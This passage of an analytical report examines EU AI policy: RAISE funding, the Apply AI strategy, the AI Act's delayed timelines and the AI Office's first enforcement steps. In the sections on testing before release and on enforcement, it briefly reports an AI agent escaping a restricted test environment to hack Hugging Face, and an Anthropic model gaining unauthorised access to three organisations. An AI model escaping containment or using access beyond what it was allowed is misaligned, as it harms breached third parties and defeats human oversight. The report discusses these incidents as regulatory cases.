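RAISE began as the European AI research council that von der Leyen promised in 2024. It is a virtual institute that coordinates resources held elsewhere. In October 2025 EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described the plan as a "CERN for AI", which is misleading because CERN has a site, a permanent staff and its own accelerators. Being virtual made RAISE much quicker to start and spared the Commission a contest between governments over where to build it.

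RAISE has two lines of work. "Science for AI" is basic research on AI itself, including safe and secure frontier models. "AI in Science" is the use of AI in other fields, such as cancer treatment or predicting the impact of earthquakes. It pools four kinds of resources for both:

- **Computing.** The Commission set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power, including gigafactories.
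- **Data.** Researchers get help with finding gaps in the available data and with cleaning and combining datasets.
- **Talent.** Networks of laboratories and doctoral programmes are to train scientists and attract them from abroad. The October 2025 figure was €58 million, but Gülen (2025), in *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*, gives €75 million for training at the launch a month later.
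- **Funding.** The Commission wants to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion, with a larger share for science. The AI Track's *EU Launches €1 Billion “Apply AI” and “AI in Science” Strategies* (2025) lists this goal alongside the other sums.

### The pilot

The RAISE pilot, which began in Copenhagen in November 2025, has €107 million from Horizon Europe. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* lists the €600 million for computing as a separate contribution. Gülen presents it as part of the pilot, but that is impossible because the sum is more than five times the pilot's whole budget.

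The pilot consists of five topics in Horizon Europe's work programme for 2026 and 2027. Research teams apply for grants in the usual way, but the topics sit in a "horizontal" part of the programme that cuts across disciplines. When the Commission published its strategies, it left RAISE's governance to be developed alongside the pilot. It also planned to bring a group of leading European AI laboratories into RAISE to contribute to the Frontier AI Initiative.

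For laboratories, 2026 was mainly a year of applying for money. Horizon Europe projects usually start several months after the deadline for proposals, so most of the pilot's research will probably begin in 2027 or later. Researchers will have to use existing supercomputers until the gigafactories are available, in 2028 at the earliest.

Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reported worries about the scale, speed and flexibility of RAISE. The pilot's budget supports the worry about scale. Doubling Horizon Europe's AI spending would bring it to just over €3 billion a year, which implies that the programme already spends about €1.5 billion. The pilot gets roughly €54 million a year, less than 4% of that current spending.

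Speed is the more serious problem. The Commission wrote the pilot's topics in 2025 for research that will mostly happen from 2027, and AI changes too much in two years for that to work well. At the launch, Zaharieva described RAISE more modestly than the CERN comparison does: "With RAISE we are starting a community to promote scientific excellence," as quoted in EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. A pilot is a reasonable way to start a community, but it won't close the gap with the United States and China.

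### Spent, committed and hoped for

| Sum | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About €1 billion | Apply AI | Drawn from existing programmes, call by call |
| €9 million | Medical-imaging pilots | Committed; applications closed in October |
| €107 million | RAISE pilot | Committed through calls in 2026 and 2027 |
| €58 million, later €75 million | Training and talent networks | Committed; may overlap with the pilot |
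| €600 million | Computing access for researchers and start-ups | Set aside, but no gigafactory exists yet |
| Over €3 billion a year | AI across Horizon Europe | Hoped for |

The Commission has announced how much money it plans to mobilise, but not the total that firms and laboratories have received. They have probably received little from RAISE so far. The €600 million may also be part of the €1 billion that the EU has set aside for the first phase of the gigafactories, since both come from the current budget. If so, adding the two counts the same money twice.

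The €3 billion is the least certain figure. Horizon Europe ends with the current long-term budget in 2027, which leaves one year to double its AI spending. Any lasting increase depends on the next research programme, which has no agreed budget yet.

### Does Apply AI deal with what holds firms back?

In the October Eurobarometer poll, high costs and a shortage of skills were the main obstacles to wider use. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that small firms lag behind large ones in every country she studied. She also found that higher AI use goes with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. This doesn't prove that AI raised productivity, because productive firms can also afford more AI. In his foreword, the association's president, Vladimír Dlouhý,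 wrote that firms also need skills, investment, data, infrastructure and changes in how they organise work.

Apply AI does more to build skills than to cut costs. The Commission offers training tailored to each sector and plans to fund master's programmes that combine AI with business. The hubs can help a small firm avoid buying the wrong product, but the firm still has to pay for the product it chooses and for the staff time to install it.

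The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, backed the strategy in January 2026. But the EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) called for swift, concrete action, especially for small and growing firms.

The Commission also set no target for how many firms should be using AI by a given year. It would reply that Apply AI is "not a top-down initiative" and that the Observatory will provide indicators. A binding target would make little sense, because the Commission cannot order firms to buy software. But a published goal for small firms would still have been useful, because adoption is rising anyway and without one the Commission could claim credit for growth it did not cause.

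Snabe's blueprint of November 2026 is more focused, with six priority sectors, all already in Apply AI. It leaves out telecoms, energy, climate and culture as sectors in their own right. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that each of the ten proposals has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months, and that Snabe delivered the blueprint early because AI was moving so fast. One goal is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. The blueprint also lists "targeted financing" among its conditions for success, which is closer to what small firms say they need. But The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) points out that the blueprint is not binding. The Commission still has to turn the proposals into programmes and find the money.

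## Can the Commission promote AI and enforce the AI Act at the same time?

The Commission wants many more European firms to use AI, and it also enforces the law that limits how they may use it. So far it has done both, but the push for adoption has affected when the rules apply. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, after the Commission proposed a delay. The safety duties for the most capable models did not change, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August.

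### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as AI that manipulates people in harmful ways or scores them unfairly.

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems under strict conditions. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or border control. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and make sure humans can oversee the systems.

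Every developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test and secure them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents among the risks.

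| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
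| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### One commissioner, one office

Like Virkkunen, the AI Office both promotes and regulates AI. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The other 73 belong to four teams that work mainly on research, innovation and the use of AI. The office's lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, advises on both adoption and model testing.

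There is a good argument for giving the Commission both roles, because few people understand advanced models well and officials who see how firms use AI should write more practical guidance. The risk is that the Commission goes easy on companies it wants to succeed. That risk is fairly small with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, but it would be greater in a case against Mistral, the leading French model developer.

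### From "no pause" to a delay

In the Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission called the safety of European AI a selling point and said the AI Act's success would depend on how workable its rules were. Its main promise on this point was the Service Desk, the AI Office's free help desk for companies. The Commission also used the consultation on Apply AI, its AI adoption strategy, to ask firms about their difficulties with the Act, and planned to use the answers when it reviewed whether to simplify digital law (European Commission).

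In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind InvestAI's private pledges. Virkkunen had said in June that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the technical standards were late. But the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, responded to the letter by ruling out any pause.

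On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing severe risks before release and to deciding in advance which risks they will not accept. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

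Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay after all. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, would start the high-risk rules once standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the timetable for new general-purpose models.

### What Parliament and the Council adopted

Negotiators had hoped for a deal in April 2026 but disagreed about how the Act should apply to products already covered by their own safety laws (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They reached a deal in May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

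Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's flexible start date with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed, which gave companies certainty and the longest proposed delay.

The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) also lets some systems remain exempt after the new date. A high-risk system already on sale before then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years. Many makers will probably lose this exemption soon because software changes quickly, but it could last much longer for AI built into equipment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

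Several other changes reduce companies' duties:

- **Training.** Firms no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, only to take steps that support their learning.
- **Machinery.** AI in machines moves to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission has to add matching safety requirements there by August 2028.
- **Safety components.** A narrower definition leaves out AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people.
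- **Overlapping laws.** The Commission can switch off specific duties for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

But lawmakers also made the Act stricter. They added the two bans on sexual images. They gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect those companies' premises, demand access to their systems and impose daily penalties.

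### Are the duties for the most capable models any weaker?

The Omnibus did not change the articles on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and fines for general-purpose models. The one related change is that the Commission can no longer approve the code of practice through a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. Lawmakers argued that this approval had little legal effect. Developers that don't sign the code still have the same duties.

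An older gap, however, concerns testing before a model's release. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that it was unclear how the Act applied to the incident, because the Act generally exempts such testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

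The Commission still has a reasonable argument. Once a company sells an advanced model in the EU, it has to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of it. An escape during testing is strong evidence about that risk, even if the test itself was exempt. But the AI Office would be acting after the harm, and closing the gap properly would require changing the law.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

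Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

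On 11 September Regnier, who had ruled out a pause the year before, said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would undermine the Commission's push for AI adoption by taking some of the best AI tools away from European firms. Fines and orders to fix specific problems are more likely.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of enforcement. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily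 were insufficient.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months is not slow for a new regulator, but AI developers have released several new models since the incidents.

Part of the problem is that the Commission has only about 70 people, split roughly evenly between its regulation and safety teams, to supervise the world's largest AI developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, but that figure fits the regulation team alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

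### Who is right about the delay?

The Commission argues that clear, workable rules help adoption. Virkkunen told a conference in autumn 2026 that regulation can build the trust innovation depends on, Politico reported. There is little evidence either way, because the high-risk rules have not yet applied. In the October Eurobarometer poll, the main obstacles to adoption were cost and skills. The Commission also weakened its case for clarity, because firms that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline learned only weeks beforehand that they had at least another 16 months.

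Industry had a good argument for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. Without agreed technical standards, a company cannot easily tell whether its product complies. Many governments were not ready either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. The argument was much weaker for general-purpose models. Their developers had the code of practice more than a year before they could face fines, and lawmakers were right to refuse them a delay.

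Businesses also hold differing views. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained about Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face attack.

Critics see the Omnibus as deregulation under pressure from business and the United States. The campaign network European Digital Rights and more than 100 other organisations opposed the whole package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. The critics' case on business pressure is strong, because a group of large companies asked for a pause in July and the Commission proposed part of it in November. The late standards were a real problem, but so was the late guidance, much of which the Commission itself was responsible for producing.

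The case on American pressure is weaker, at least for the AI Act. American developers have the most to fear from the rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers did not change, and from the AI Office's wider powers. European makers of high-risk products gain at least as much from the delay. The US government could still influence enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

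Two members of Parliament from opposing camps have criticised how the Act is being enforced. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat from von der Leyen's own party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Their complaint is more urgent than the dispute over high-risk dates because it concerns the most capable models, where a mistake could do the most damage.

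### Does the money come with AI Act conditions?

In the Action Plan, the Commission made public grants for gigafactories subject to the EU's state aid rules, but it set no condition about the AI Act. The Act applies to companies that sell or use AI in the EU, whether or not they receive public money. A gigafactory operator that only rents out chips has no duties as a model developer, although its customers may.

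Apply AI's grants similarly give the AI Office no extra power over recipients, because they have to obey EU law anyway. RAISE differs in that the Act exempts models that scientists develop and use solely for research.

The Commission could go further and require anyone who trains a model with systemic risk on publicly supported chips to sign the safety chapter of the code of practice. The main developers have already signed it, so the condition would change little for them, but it would bind newcomers before they release anything.
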